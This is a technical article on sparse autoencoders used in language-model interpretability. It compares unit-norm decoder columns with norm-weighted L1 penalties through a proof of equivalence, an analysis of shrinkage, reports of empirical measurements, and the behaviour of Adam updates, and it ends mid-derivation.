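# Unit-norm decoders and norm-weighted sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

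## Why a sparse autoencoder must control the length of its decoder columns

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can examine one at a time. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by taking it apart. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies on language processing alone. Several groups have also trained suites of sparse autoencoders on open models, including He, Wang and colleagues (2026), who covered three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*.

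Each of these autoencoders contains many vectors called decoder columns. In October 2023 Anthropic published a training recipe that kept every column at length one. Six months later it published another that let the lengths vary and counted them in the training loss instead. Some rule about length is needed because of how the loss measures sparsity.

### From activations to latents

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which form a vector x with n entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a layer where n is 512. Most of these entries, or neurons, do not track a single concept. For example, the paper describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

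The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the n-dimensional space. The directions are nearly perpendicular, though they cannot all be exactly perpendicular, and the scheme works because only a few concepts are present at any one time. The hypothesis may be partly wrong, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that an accurate, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if some of the model's computation did not fit the hypothesis.

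To find such directions, researchers try to write every activation vector as a sum of a few vectors drawn from one long list. A sparse autoencoder does this in two layers. The encoder turns x into m numbers, with m usually much larger than n:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a row of weights, b_i is a bias, and the ReLU function replaces any negative number with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of x from those numbers:

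x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

Each hidden unit of this network is called a *latent*. Many papers call latents "features", but others use that word for the concepts in the model itself. Latent i has an encoder row e_i, a bias b_i and a *decoder column* d_i, the vector it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation f_i. Together, the decoder columns form the *dictionary*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token.

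Latent i adds the vector f_i d_i to the reconstruction. The length of this vector is f_i‖d_i‖, where ‖d_i‖ is the Euclidean length of the decoder column, and we call it the latent's *contribution*.

Training adjusts all the weights to make a loss small. In its simplest form the loss for one input is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the activations. Because ReLU never gives a negative number, this is just the sum of the activations. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the error.

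Researchers want to keep *L0*, the average number of latents active on an input, low. Gradient descent can't minimize L0 directly because a count changes in jumps and has no slope, so researchers penalize the L1 sum instead. L1 is an imperfect substitute because it also depends on how large each activation is. Latents with activations of 10 and 0.01 each add one to the count, but the first adds a thousand times as much to the L1 penalty.

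### The scale ambiguity

This sensitivity to size makes it possible to lower the penalty without making the latents sparser. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c times ReLU(z), so multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by c multiplies its activation by c on every input. Dividing the decoder column by c cancels the change exactly. The latent still adds the same vector and is active on the same inputs, so the squared error and L0 don't change. This freedom to rescale a latent is called the *scale ambiguity*.

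Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 and a decoder column of length 1. It contributes a vector of length 10 to the reconstruction, and its plain L1 penalty is 10λ. If we multiply the activation by c = 1/1000 and divide the column by c, the activation falls to 0.01 and the column grows to length 1,000. The contribution is unchanged, but the penalty falls to 0.01λ. Making c smaller still brings the penalty as close to zero as we like.

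Applying the same rescaling to all m latents can bring the whole penalty as close to zero as one likes without switching off a single latent. λ then no longer enforces sparsity, since even an autoencoder with every latent active on every input would incur almost no penalty. The loss has no useful minimum, because any setting with a penalty above zero can be rescaled to give the same reconstructions with a lower penalty. Making c slightly smaller than one lowers the loss from any such setting, so gradient descent can exploit this wherever training happens to be. Templeton and colleagues call this "cheating" the penalty. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Jumping Ahead* that an L1 penalty on activations cannot enforce sparsity unless something else restrains the parameters.

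The problem arose before sparse autoencoders were applied to language models. Sparse coding, from which these methods descend, commonly limits each column to a length of at most one. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) describes the model with this limit, but for a different reason, which is to stop a few columns with large weights from dominating the reconstruction. Under an L1 penalty, limiting the length to at most one is nearly equivalent to fixing it at one, because a column in use that was shorter than one could lower the loss by growing to the limit while its activation shrank to match.

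### Two remedies

Two methods prevent the autoencoder from lowering its sparsity penalty through this rescaling. The *unit-norm constraint* requires every decoder column to have length one, which the training program enforces by dividing each column by its current length after each step. The *norm-weighted penalty* lets column lengths vary but multiplies each activation by the length of its column before summing, so rescaling doesn't change the penalty.

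| | Unit-norm constraint (October 2023) | Norm-weighted penalty (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for one input | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i | ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖ |
| Length of decoder columns | ‖d_i‖ = 1 for every latent | any length |
| Charge for activation 10, column length 1 | 10λ | 10λ |
| Charge for activation 0.01, column length 1,000 | forbidden | 10λ |

In the right-hand column, the penalty applies to each latent's contribution. Rescaling does not change that contribution, so it does not reduce the penalty. A short proof shows that the losses have the same minimum, so any difference between the schemes must arise during training.

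Bricken and colleagues brought the unit-norm constraint to language models in their October 2023 recipe. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) credits it to both them and Huben and colleagues, who worked in parallel. Tom Conerly and four co-authors introduced the norm-weighted penalty in the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, and believed it was their most important change since the earlier recipe. Researchers at Google DeepMind later named it *reparameterisation-invariant L1*, or RI-L1, in *Jumping Ahead*.

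Unit-norm decoders and norm-weighted penalties both remain in use. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, combine unit-norm columns with a plain L1 penalty to study networks that solve equations from physics. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) uses the same combination on the attention heads of a language model and builds the division by length into the decoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also normalises its decoder columns during training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, describe both methods but use the norm-weighted penalty throughout, partly because it removes the need for a constrained optimiser.

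The two recipes also differ in ways the table doesn't show. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the n entries of the vector, while the April 2024 loss sums it, so the same λ weights sparsity differently in each. They also subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding it, which the later recipe does not do. When column lengths are free, an f_i of 2 could mean a large contribution or a tiny one, depending on the length of the column. After training, Anthropic therefore divides every column by its length and multiplies the matching encoder row and bias by that length. Because of the scale ambiguity, this leaves the reconstructions unchanged, and each activation now equals the size of its latent's contribution. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that without some correction for scale, setting a latent to one in two different dictionaries may not be an equal intervention on the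 model.

### Shrinkage and dead latents

Controlling the length of the decoder columns does not stop an L1 penalty from causing *shrinkage*, the systematic underestimation of active latents' contributions, also called feature suppression. Shrinkage occurs even in an autoencoder with a single latent, a column of length one and no biases. Let the input be 1 and the activation a. The loss is (1 − a)² + λa, and setting its derivative to zero gives a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the example that Rajamanoharan and Conmy's team use, the loss is lowest when the reconstruction is 1/2, even though the autoencoder could reconstruct the input perfectly. An input of strength g is reconstructed as g − λ/2, or as 0 if g is below λ/2, so stronger inputs lose a smaller fraction of their strength.

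Shrinkage here concerns the product of a latent's activation and the length of its decoder column, so a small activation alone is not a sign of it. The latent with an activation of 0.01 and a column of length 1,000 still contributes its full 10.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, measured the effect in unit-norm autoencoders trained on Pythia-70m, a small open language model. In five of its six layers, the reconstructions averaged between 84 and 89 per cent of the length of the original vectors. They then froze the encoder, added a scaling factor for each latent, and retrained the decoder without a sparsity penalty, which raised the figures to between 92 and 98 per cent. So the penalty probably explains a good part of the shortfall, but some of it has other causes, such as concepts that have no latent in the dictionary.

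A *dead latent* is one that has not activated over a long sample of data. It takes up memory and contributes nothing. It also tends to stay dead, because where ReLU outputs zero, no gradient flows back to the latent's encoder row or bias, and its decoder column, which is multiplied by that zero, gets no gradient either. The number of latents counted as dead depends on the length of the sample. Templeton and colleagues and the April 2024 recipe both use ten million tokens or samples. Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors at their batch size, which gives a rare but healthy latent a better chance to activate.

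Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by *resampling*, which means re-initialising them during training. At four points in a run of a million steps, they sampled an input for each dead latent with probability proportional to the square of the input's loss, which favoured inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. They scaled this input to unit length and used it as the latent's new decoder column. They pointed the encoder row in the same direction, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set the latent's bias to zero, so that it would fire only weakly at first and disturb the other latents as little as possible. They found that resampling lowered the loss and increased the number of latents that were likely to be interpretable, though each round caused a sudden spike in the loss.

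The April 2024 recipe does not use resampling. It uses *transpose initialisation*, in which each latent's encoder row starts out identical to its decoder column and the two then train separately. The columns start in random directions with a short fixed length, typically about 0.1. Anthropic changed the initialisation, the treatment of dead latents and the penalty together, and did not test every choice separately, so a better result from the new recipe does not by itself show that the norm-weighted penalty caused the improvement.

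We can use the evidence to check whether moving from unit-norm columns to the norm-weighted penalty reduced shrinkage, left fewer latents dead, and improved feature quality. Feature quality here means that a person can describe when a latent is active, and that changing its activation alters the model's output in a way that fits the description.

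## Mathematical analysis: both schemes have the same optimum and the same shrinkage

We can convert any autoencoder with free decoder column lengths into one with unit-norm columns, one latent at a time, without changing its reconstructions or its loss. Forbidding long columns and penalizing long ones therefore lead to the same lowest loss and the same best solutions, and the L1 penalty causes the same shrinkage in both.

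### Proof that the two problems are equivalent

Suppose both schemes use the same data, number of latents m, coefficient λ and measure of squared error. The unit-norm scheme minimises the average loss with the penalty λ Σ f_i over autoencoders whose decoder columns d_i all have length one. The norm-weighted scheme uses the penalty λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖ instead and allows columns of any length.

Half of the proof is showing that the lowest norm-weighted loss cannot be higher than the lowest unit-norm loss. When every decoder column has length one, each factor ‖d_i‖ equals one, so the two losses are equal. Every unit-norm autoencoder is therefore also allowed in the norm-weighted problem, with the same loss.

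For the other half, take any autoencoder with free column lengths, and suppose for now that no column has length zero. Write s_i for the length ‖d_i‖ and replace the parameters of each latent as follows:

e_i′ = s_i e_i,  b_i′ = s_i b_i,  d_i′ = d_i / s_i

The new column has length one. ReLU is positively homogeneous, which means that ReLU(sz) = s ReLU(z) for every positive s, so the new activation is

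f_i′ = ReLU(s_i e_i · x + s_i b_i) = s_i f_i = f_i‖d_i‖

The latent now adds f_i′ d_i′ = (s_i f_i)(d_i / s_i) = f_i d_i to the reconstruction, as before. This holds for every latent and the decoder bias is unchanged, so x̂ is the same on every input. The plain L1 penalty on the new activations is λ Σ f_i′ = λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖, which equals the original norm-weighted penalty. The new autoencoder satisfies the unit-norm constraint and has the same loss as the original, so the lowest unit-norm loss cannot be higher than the lowest norm-weighted loss. The reverse inequality also holds, and the two are therefore equal.

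A latent whose decoder column has length zero needs separate treatment because we cannot divide by that length. The latent adds nothing to the reconstruction, and its norm-weighted penalty is zero however large its activation. We can replace its column with any column of length one and set its encoder row and bias to zero, which makes its activation zero on every input. The reconstruction and the loss stay the same, but L0 can fall because the latent may have been active before.

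The correspondence holds for all autoencoders without zero-length columns, not only the optimal ones. An autoencoder with free columns is determined by its unit-norm version and a list of m column lengths, and the norm-weighted loss depends only on the unit-norm version. The autoencoder is therefore a local minimum of the norm-weighted problem exactly when its unit-norm version is a local minimum of the unit-norm problem. Freeing the column lengths does not remove any of the local minima in which training could get stuck. It can still change the route that gradient descent takes, because the size and direction of each step depend on the parameterization.

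The October 2023 recipe subtracts the decoder bias from the input before encoding. This does not affect the proof, because e_i · (x − b_dec) + b_i equals e_i · x + (b_i − e_i · b_dec). The subtraction is therefore equivalent to changing the encoder bias, which leaves the set of available functions unchanged. Weight decay, a common loss term that penalizes the squared weights, would break the equivalence because rescaling a latent changes those squares. The April 2024 recipe does not use weight decay.

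Anthropic applies the same rescaling as in the proof to every dictionary after training. The rescaled dictionary satisfies the unit-norm constraint, and its plain L1 loss equals its norm-weighted loss before rescaling. So if norm-weighted training reaches a lower loss than unit-norm training with the same data, m and λ, the unit-norm run did not reach the lowest loss possible under its constraint.

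### The same equivalence in sparse coding

Sparse coding researchers used both schemes long before anyone applied them to language models. The limit on column length was already standard when *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) described dictionary learning. In *Saturating Auto-Encoders*, Goroshin and LeCun (2013) described a "scale ambiguity" in autoencoders with an L1 penalty and removed it by rescaling the decoder columns to length one after every ten gradient updates.

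In their paper on Gated autoencoders, Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the norm of each decoder column at exactly one for simplicity. They mentioned that limiting the norms to at most one can instead help distinguish productive directions from unproductive ones, since training doesn't push a column's norm up to the limit if the column never contributes.

The norm-weighted penalty itself appears in Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*. They factor a table of data into a dictionary and a table of coefficients. Let v_m be the m-th dictionary element, and let u_m be the list of its coefficients over all the examples. They prove that three ways of penalising a factorisation are equivalent:

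- half the sum of ‖u_m‖² + ‖v_m‖², with elements of any length
- the sum of the products ‖u_m‖‖v_m‖, with elements of any length
- the sum of ‖u_m‖, with every element held at ‖v_m‖ = 1

The proof uses the same freedom to rescale. Multiplying u_m by s and dividing v_m by s leaves the factorisation unchanged. If u_m has norm p and v_m has norm q, the squared penalty becomes ½(s²p² + q²/s²), whose minimum, at s² = q/p, is pq. The product of the norms is pq for every s, so we can choose the s that gives v_m length one.

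Bach and colleagues allow any norm on the coefficients. If we choose the L1 norm and assume non-negative activations, ‖u_m‖ is the sum of one latent's activations over the whole dataset, and the sum of products becomes the total of f_i‖d_i‖ over all latents and examples. Their formulation therefore included the norm-weighted penalty more than fifteen years before the April 2024 recipe. It has no encoder, so the coefficients for each example can take any values. A sparse autoencoder has to compute its activations from x, so the proof above also needs the homogeneity of ReLU.

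A third remedy puts no restriction on the decoder. *Sparse Coding with Multi-Layer Decoders Using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) adds a penalty whenever the standard deviation of a latent's activations over a batch of images falls below a fixed threshold, so the activations cannot all become tiny. Evtimova and LeCun designed the method for decoders with several layers, where it is less clear which weights to normalise, but they also tested it on linear dictionaries. When they removed both the variance penalty and the limit on column length, the L1 norm of the activations collapsed, as expected from the scale ambiguity.

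With variance regularisation, linear dictionaries learned features similar to those of unit-norm dictionaries. On patches of photographs, they left 77.3 per cent of activations at zero and reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 27.3 decibels, compared with 74.6 per cent and 26.9 decibels for a unit-norm dictionary. They performed worse under heavy noise, reaching 12.2 decibels on badly corrupted handwritten digits, compared with 15.7 for a unit-norm dictionary. Variance regularisation is not equivalent to the other two remedies, because rescaling a latent still changes the loss, so these differences may not come from training alone.

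### Why shrinkage is the same under both schemes

One might expect free columns to reduce shrinkage. If the penalty pushes an activation down, the column could grow to make up for it. To see whether it does, consider a single latent whose column points in the right direction, and an input that contains the latent's concept at true size a. Let u = f‖d‖ be the latent's contribution. Under the norm-weighted penalty, the loss is

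(a − u)² + λu

Under the unit-norm constraint, ‖d‖ is one, u equals f, and the loss is the same expression. Setting its derivative to zero, as before, gives

u = a − λ/2

The length of the column does not appear in the answer.

With a = 10 and λ = 5, the default in the April 2024 recipe, the best contribution is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. The squared error is 6.25 and the penalty is 37.5, for a loss of 43.75. Perfect reconstruction has no error but a penalty of 50. Shortening the contribution by δ from perfect reconstruction reduces the penalty by 5δ and increases the squared error by δ², so further shortening lowers the loss until δ reaches 2.5.

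Column length changes the activation that produces this contribution and nothing else:

| | Column length 1 | Column length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation f | 7.5 | 75 |
| Contribution f‖d‖ | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Squared error | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Norm-weighted penalty | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Loss | 43.75 | 43.75 |

Anthropic's conversion turns the right-hand column of the table into the left-hand one.

Growing the column does reduce shrinkage under a plain L1 penalty with no constraint. If we hold the column at length 10 and penalize only f, the best contribution is 10 − 0.25 = 9.75, because each unit of contribution now adds a tenth as much penalty. Both schemes prevent this, since it reduces shrinkage by weakening the penalty, exactly as a tenfold cut in λ would.

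The derivation assumes a single latent, with no interference from others, and an activation that we can choose freely for each input. The last assumption does not change the result for a single latent, because a unit-length encoder row along the decoder column and a bias of −λ/2 give the best activation for every input size above λ/2. With many latents, a single-layer encoder generally cannot produce the best activations for all inputs at once, which adds errors that the formula leaves out.

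Interference changes the amount of shrinkage equally under both schemes, because its effect depends on the directions of the columns and not on their lengths. If several active latents have perpendicular columns, the squared error splits into separate terms and each latent loses λ/2. If two active latents have columns with cosine similarity ρ (the cosine of the angle between them), each loses λ/(2(1 + ρ)), provided both stay active. With λ = 5, each loses 2 when ρ = 0.25 and 5 when ρ = −0.5.

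*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) links further shrinkage to superposition. In its theoretical analysis, a concept's recovered value shrinks more when more other concepts overlap with its dimension in the model. In one worked example, two overlapping values of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0, while a value with no overlap is recovered unchanged.

A larger dictionary does not remove shrinkage from the optimum. By the triangle inequality, ‖x̂‖ ≤ Σ f_i‖d_i‖ when there is no decoder bias, so the loss on an input x is at least ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖x̂‖. This lower bound is smallest when x̂ points along x and has length ‖x‖ − λ/2. Bach and colleagues show that, with an L1 norm on the coefficients and no limit on dictionary size, the best factorisation reaches this bound. It makes each example its own dictionary element, uses one coefficient per example, and shortens every example by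 the same amount. Such a dictionary memorises the data without revealing its structure, so a lower loss does not guarantee better features under either scheme.

### Measurements of shrinkage

Wright and Sharkey's autoencoders for Pythia-70m, which have 2,048 latents per layer, provide a check on the one-latent formula. They divided the squared error by 512, the number of entries in each vector, and set λ to 0.002. Multiplying the whole loss by 512 gives a λ of 1.024 in the notation used here, so the formula predicts that each active latent's activation shrinks by about 0.51, regardless of how strongly or how often the latent activates.

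They tested this in the fifth layer by measuring how much each latent's average activation rose when they retrained the decoder without a penalty. The rise had almost no correlation with the logarithm of the activation's strength (−0.08), as the formula predicts. But it had a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the latent's frequency, where the formula predicts none. When they controlled for frequency, the rise also correlated with strength (0.38). So the penalty does not shrink every latent's activation by the same amount in a real autoencoder. Interference could explain part of this, since latents differ in how often they are active together with others.

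Their repair shows how much the lost strength affects the language model's predictions. Replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions raises the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Adding one learned scaling factor per latent alone removed about 16 per cent of this increase and 6 per cent of the squared error. Retraining the decoder columns and bias as well raised these reductions to 24 and 9 per cent. The encoder was frozen, so the same latents stayed active. Training the original autoencoder for longer on the same data barely changed the error, so the gains came from the repair. Versions that retrained the encoder without a penalty lost much of their sparsity.

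The length ratio that Wright and Sharkey used overstates shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an imperfect autoencoder returns vectors that are too short even when it has no bias towards small outputs. For an autoencoder without this bias, the mean of ‖x̂‖² equals the mean of ‖x‖² minus the mean squared error. If that error is 19 per cent of the mean of ‖x‖², the root-mean-square length of the reconstructions is 90 per cent of the inputs', even without shrinkage.

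Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a different measure, γ, the number by which every reconstruction should be divided to minimise the squared error. A γ of one means no overall bias, and a γ below one means shrinkage. In the example with a = 10 and λ = 5, γ is 0.75. They trained unit-norm autoencoders on Gemma-7B, an open Google model. At layer 20 of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, six runs kept more than 85 per cent of their latents alive. Among these runs, γ was 0.77 at the largest λ and 0.87 at a λ one third as large.

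Shrinkage still appears under the better measure, and it grows with the penalty, consistent with the formula. Other runs on the residual stream gave values above one, including one of 2.18. In nearly all of those runs, fewer than a quarter of the latents stayed alive, and the one-latent formula is a poor guide to an autoencoder with so few live latents.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a more direct test. It freezes the decoder and the set of latents that a trained autoencoder activated on each held-out input, then searches for the non-negative activations that minimise the squared error. For an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, this closed 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no L1 penalty, the average activation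 did not change. Since the active set was frozen, the increase cannot come from finding better latents for each input. The result fits the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, which notes that an L1 objective rewards smaller activations even when the autoencoder has already picked the correct latents.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a unit-norm autoencoder and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage, as measured by γ, but only slightly improved the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They conclude that the L1 penalty had also led to worse encoder and decoder directions. This effect cannot appear in the one-latent model, where the direction is correct from the start. The equivalence proof still covers it, because an autoencoder has the same loss under both schemes even if its directions are poor.

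The figures for Pythia and Gemma come from unit-norm autoencoders. The evidence that the norm-weighted penalty also causes shrinkage is mainly the proof and the reports of people who have used the penalty. Anthropic's post introducing the penalty lists shrinkage as a remaining problem and suggests that a fix like Wright and Sharkey's might help. Two months earlier, Anthropic suspected that shrinkage was part of the reason its reconstructions hurt the language model's performance. Brzozowski and Chung, who trained with the norm-weighted penalty in 2026, still describe L1 autoencoders as systematically underestimating active features.

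Reducing shrinkage during training requires a penalty with a different shape. If that penalty depends on the size of the activations, it must still include column length. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, in its Transformer Circuits Thread, applies a tanh function to a multiple of f_i‖d_i‖. Because tanh levels off, shrinking a strongly active latent barely lowers the penalty. The factor ‖d_i‖ keeps the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by lengthening its columns.

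## Analysis of training steps: how projection and free column lengths behave under Adam

The two schemes have the same minima, so one can outperform the other only through better optimisation. Both Anthropic recipes train with Adam, which scales the gradient separately for each weight. This scaling interacts with column length differently in each scheme.

For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages and uses them to set the step:

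m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

*AdamP* (Heo, Chun and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule in this form, where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The April 2024 recipe sets β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.999, so m reflects roughly the last ten gradients and v roughly the last thousand. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, m/√v is about one and the weight moves by about η per step. Making every gradient a hundred times larger would not change that step.

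### One update with unit-norm columns

A careful unit-norm update of a decoder column d has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to d.
2. Remove the part of g parallel to d, leaving g − (g · d)d.
3. Pass this projected gradient to Adam and take Adam's step.
4. Divide the column by its new length.

Rescaling alone enforces the constraint, and the first implementation by Bricken and colleagues did only that. They noticed that rescaling discarded every change in length after Adam had already used the gradient that caused it, so Adam was working with the wrong gradient. Projecting the gradient first gave what they called a "small but real" reduction in total loss. They published no number for the reduction and no rigorous ablations of the recipe's parts, so this is an observation from practice.

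Under plain gradient descent, the projection would make little difference. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* expands the rescaled update in powers of the learning rate η and shows that rescaling already removes the part of the gradient parallel to each decoder column, up to terms of order η².

Adam can turn a unit-norm column even when the gradient is parallel to it and should change only its length. For example, if the column is d = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is a steady positive multiple of d, plain gradient descent shortens the column and rescaling restores it exactly. Adam instead moves both coordinates by about η, to (0.6 − η, 0.8 − η), so after rescaling the column has turned by about 0.2η. The parallel part of the gradient also increases v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, which shrinks the steps that should turn the column.

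With a plain L1 penalty, this parallel part does not vanish as training converges. At the optimum of the one-latent example, the latent's contribution falls short of the true size by λ/2, so the gradient with respect to the column is −2f(λ/2)d = −λf d. For an input of size 10 and λ = 5, the activation is 7.5 and the gradient has length 37.5, all of it parallel to the column. Lengthening the column would reduce the error without raising the penalty, so every input that activates the latent pushes the column to grow, and rescaling then reverses the growth. Projection keeps this part of the gradient out of Adam's averages. That is a good reason to expect some benefit from projection, but we can't predict how much from this calculation.

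The column still needs rescaling afterwards. Suppose the gradient is perpendicular to the same column, along (0.8, −0.6). A plain gradient step lengthens the column only by order η², though *Interference Beyond Geometry* notes that even this drift accumulates over long runs. Adam rescales the gradient's two coordinates to equal size and moves the column by (−η, η), which lengthens it by about 0.2η. Momentum adds to the drift because m still contains gradients that were perpendicular to the column's earlier positions.

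Heo and colleagues address the same drift in a different setting by projecting the update after Adam's division, and *Decoupled Orthogonal Dynamics* (2026) adopts a similar rule. Both apply it to weights whose length doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient has no component parallel to the weights. Under an L1 penalty, the gradient for a unit-norm column has a large parallel component, which would remain in Adam's moving averages if only the final update were projected.

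*Interference Beyond Geometry* uses both the gradient projection and the rescaling, while Patil and colleagues describe rescaling the columns in place after each Adam update. Brzozowski and Chung consider the need for "careful synchronization with the Adam optimizer" a drawback of the unit-norm constraint.

### One update with free column lengths

With the norm-weighted penalty, the training program computes the gradient, takes Adam's step and stops there. To see what that step does, write r = x − x̂ for the part of the input still missing from the reconstruction, and d̂_i for the direction of column i, a vector of length one. For an active latent, the gradients of the loss L are

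∂L/∂f_i = ‖d_i‖(λ − 2 r · d̂_i)

∂L/∂d_i = f_i(λ d̂_i − 2r)

In each formula the term with λ comes from the penalty and the term with r from the squared error.

A short column does not exempt a latent from the penalty, because the factor ‖d_i‖ multiplies both terms of the gradient with respect to f_i. A latent's activation should rise if r · d̂_i is greater than λ/2 and fall if it is smaller, whatever the length of its column. If λ = 5 and r · d̂_i = 4, the gradient is −3 for a column of length 1 and −0.3 for a column of length 0.1, and both favour a larger activation. The encoder row's gradient is this gradient times x, and the bias's gradient equals it. Adam's division then removes most of the difference in size.

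In the formula for d_i, the penalty's term points along the column, so it shortens the column and only r can turn it. At the one-latent optimum, r equals (λ/2)d̂ and the two terms cancel. The constant push along the column that caused problems in the unit-norm scheme is gone, so projection is no longer needed. Adam's averages now track the gradient of the problem being solved.

### Short columns turn faster

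A step of fixed length turns a short column further than a long one. For a column with 512 entries and a learning rate η of 5 × 10⁻⁵, Anthropic's suggested default in April 2024, a step that moves every entry by η has length √512 × 0.00005, or about 0.0011. If the step is perpendicular to the column, it turns a column of length 1 by 0.065 degrees and a column of length 0.1 by 0.65 degrees.

Real steps are often shorter. If a gradient's sign is random from one step to the next, m is typically about 0.23 times √v, and the step shrinks to about 0.00026. The ratio between the two columns is still ten. Under plain gradient descent, it would be a hundred for latents with equal contributions, because the latent with the shorter column has the larger f_i, which multiplies the column's gradient.

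Research on normalised networks treats this ratio of step length to weight length as the effective step size. Many networks contain layers that standardise their inputs, and the weights just before such a layer affect the output only through their direction. Heo and colleagues show that under plain gradient descent these weights grow at every step, so their effective step size falls. They estimate that momentum with β = 0.9 can increase the growth in squared length up to 19-fold, which slows learning too early. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) measures the effective step size as the average angle the weights turn per update, for several optimisers including variants of Adam.

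Decoder columns only partly resemble these weights, because changing a column's length changes the loss unless the encoder changes to match. The penalty pulls the length down, while the reconstruction error may push it up. But a step of a given size still turns a longer column through a smaller angle, so a free column turns more slowly as it grows. A unit-norm column keeps the same effective step size while the learning rate is constant. Growing from 0.1 to 1 would take only about 800 full steps along the column, out of a default run of 200,000, so a free column that starts short could lose its faster turning early in training.

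The factor of ten also compares columns of different lengths, which is not quite a comparison of the two schemes. Under the April 2024 recipe's transpose initialisation, the encoder row and the column both start at length 0.1. If we convert this starting point to unit norm, the column has length 1 and the encoder row has length 0.01. The two autoencoders compute the same function, but an Adam step moves them differently:

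| Same starting function | Encoder row: length, turn per step | Decoder column: length, turn per step |
|---|---|---|
| Free column length | 0.1, about 0.65° | 0.1, about 0.65° |
| Unit-norm column | 0.01, about 6.5° | 1, about 0.065° |

Starting with short free columns makes the decoder train faster and the encoder slower than in a unit-norm run that starts from the same function. Under Adam, training a latent with a free column is roughly like training its unit-norm version with a learning rate of η/‖d_i‖ for the column and η‖d_i‖ for the encoder row and bias. These rates differ between latents and change as each column grows or shrinks. A unit-norm run that copied columns of length 1 into the encoder would start from a different function, with latent contributions a hundred times as large.

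Faster turning can also move columns in an unhelpful direction. *Interference Beyond Geometry* derives how one gradient step changes the angle between two columns that are active together, in an autoencoder whose encoder rows equal its columns and which has no biases or sparsity penalty. For two columns with a cosine similarity of 0.25 and an input that lies equally along both, the step pushes them apart if both have length 1 but pulls them together if both have length 0.1. Two columns that short reconstruct almost nothing, so r is nearly the whole input and both turn towards it. The paper's assumptions fit the start of the April 2024 recipe fairly well, when rows and columns match and the biases and λ are zero, but they stop fitting once the rows and columns diverge.

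A latent's speed also depends on how often it activates. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast a decoder learns rare and common features. If one feature is a hundred times rarer than another, plain gradient descent takes at least a hundred times as long to learn the decoder's slowest direction as its fastest. With Adam's scaling, this lower bound drops to ten times. The calculation assumes that the correct activations are already known and that v stays fixed, but it suggests that Adam only partly makes up for rarity. The calculation also leaves column lengths unconstrained, and nothing in the norm-weighted penalty specifically favours rare latents.

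### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

How long a free column stays short depends on the optimiser. Gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives an exact answer, and the scale ambiguity supplies the proof. Multiplying a latent's encoder row e and bias b by c and dividing its column d by c leaves the norm-weighted loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to c is therefore zero, and at c = 1 this says

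e · ∂L/∂e + b ∂L/∂b − d · ∂L/∂d = 0

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient. The rate of change of

‖e‖² + b² − ‖d‖²

is therefore −2 times the left-hand side above, which is zero. Each latent keeps its starting value of this quantity throughout training.

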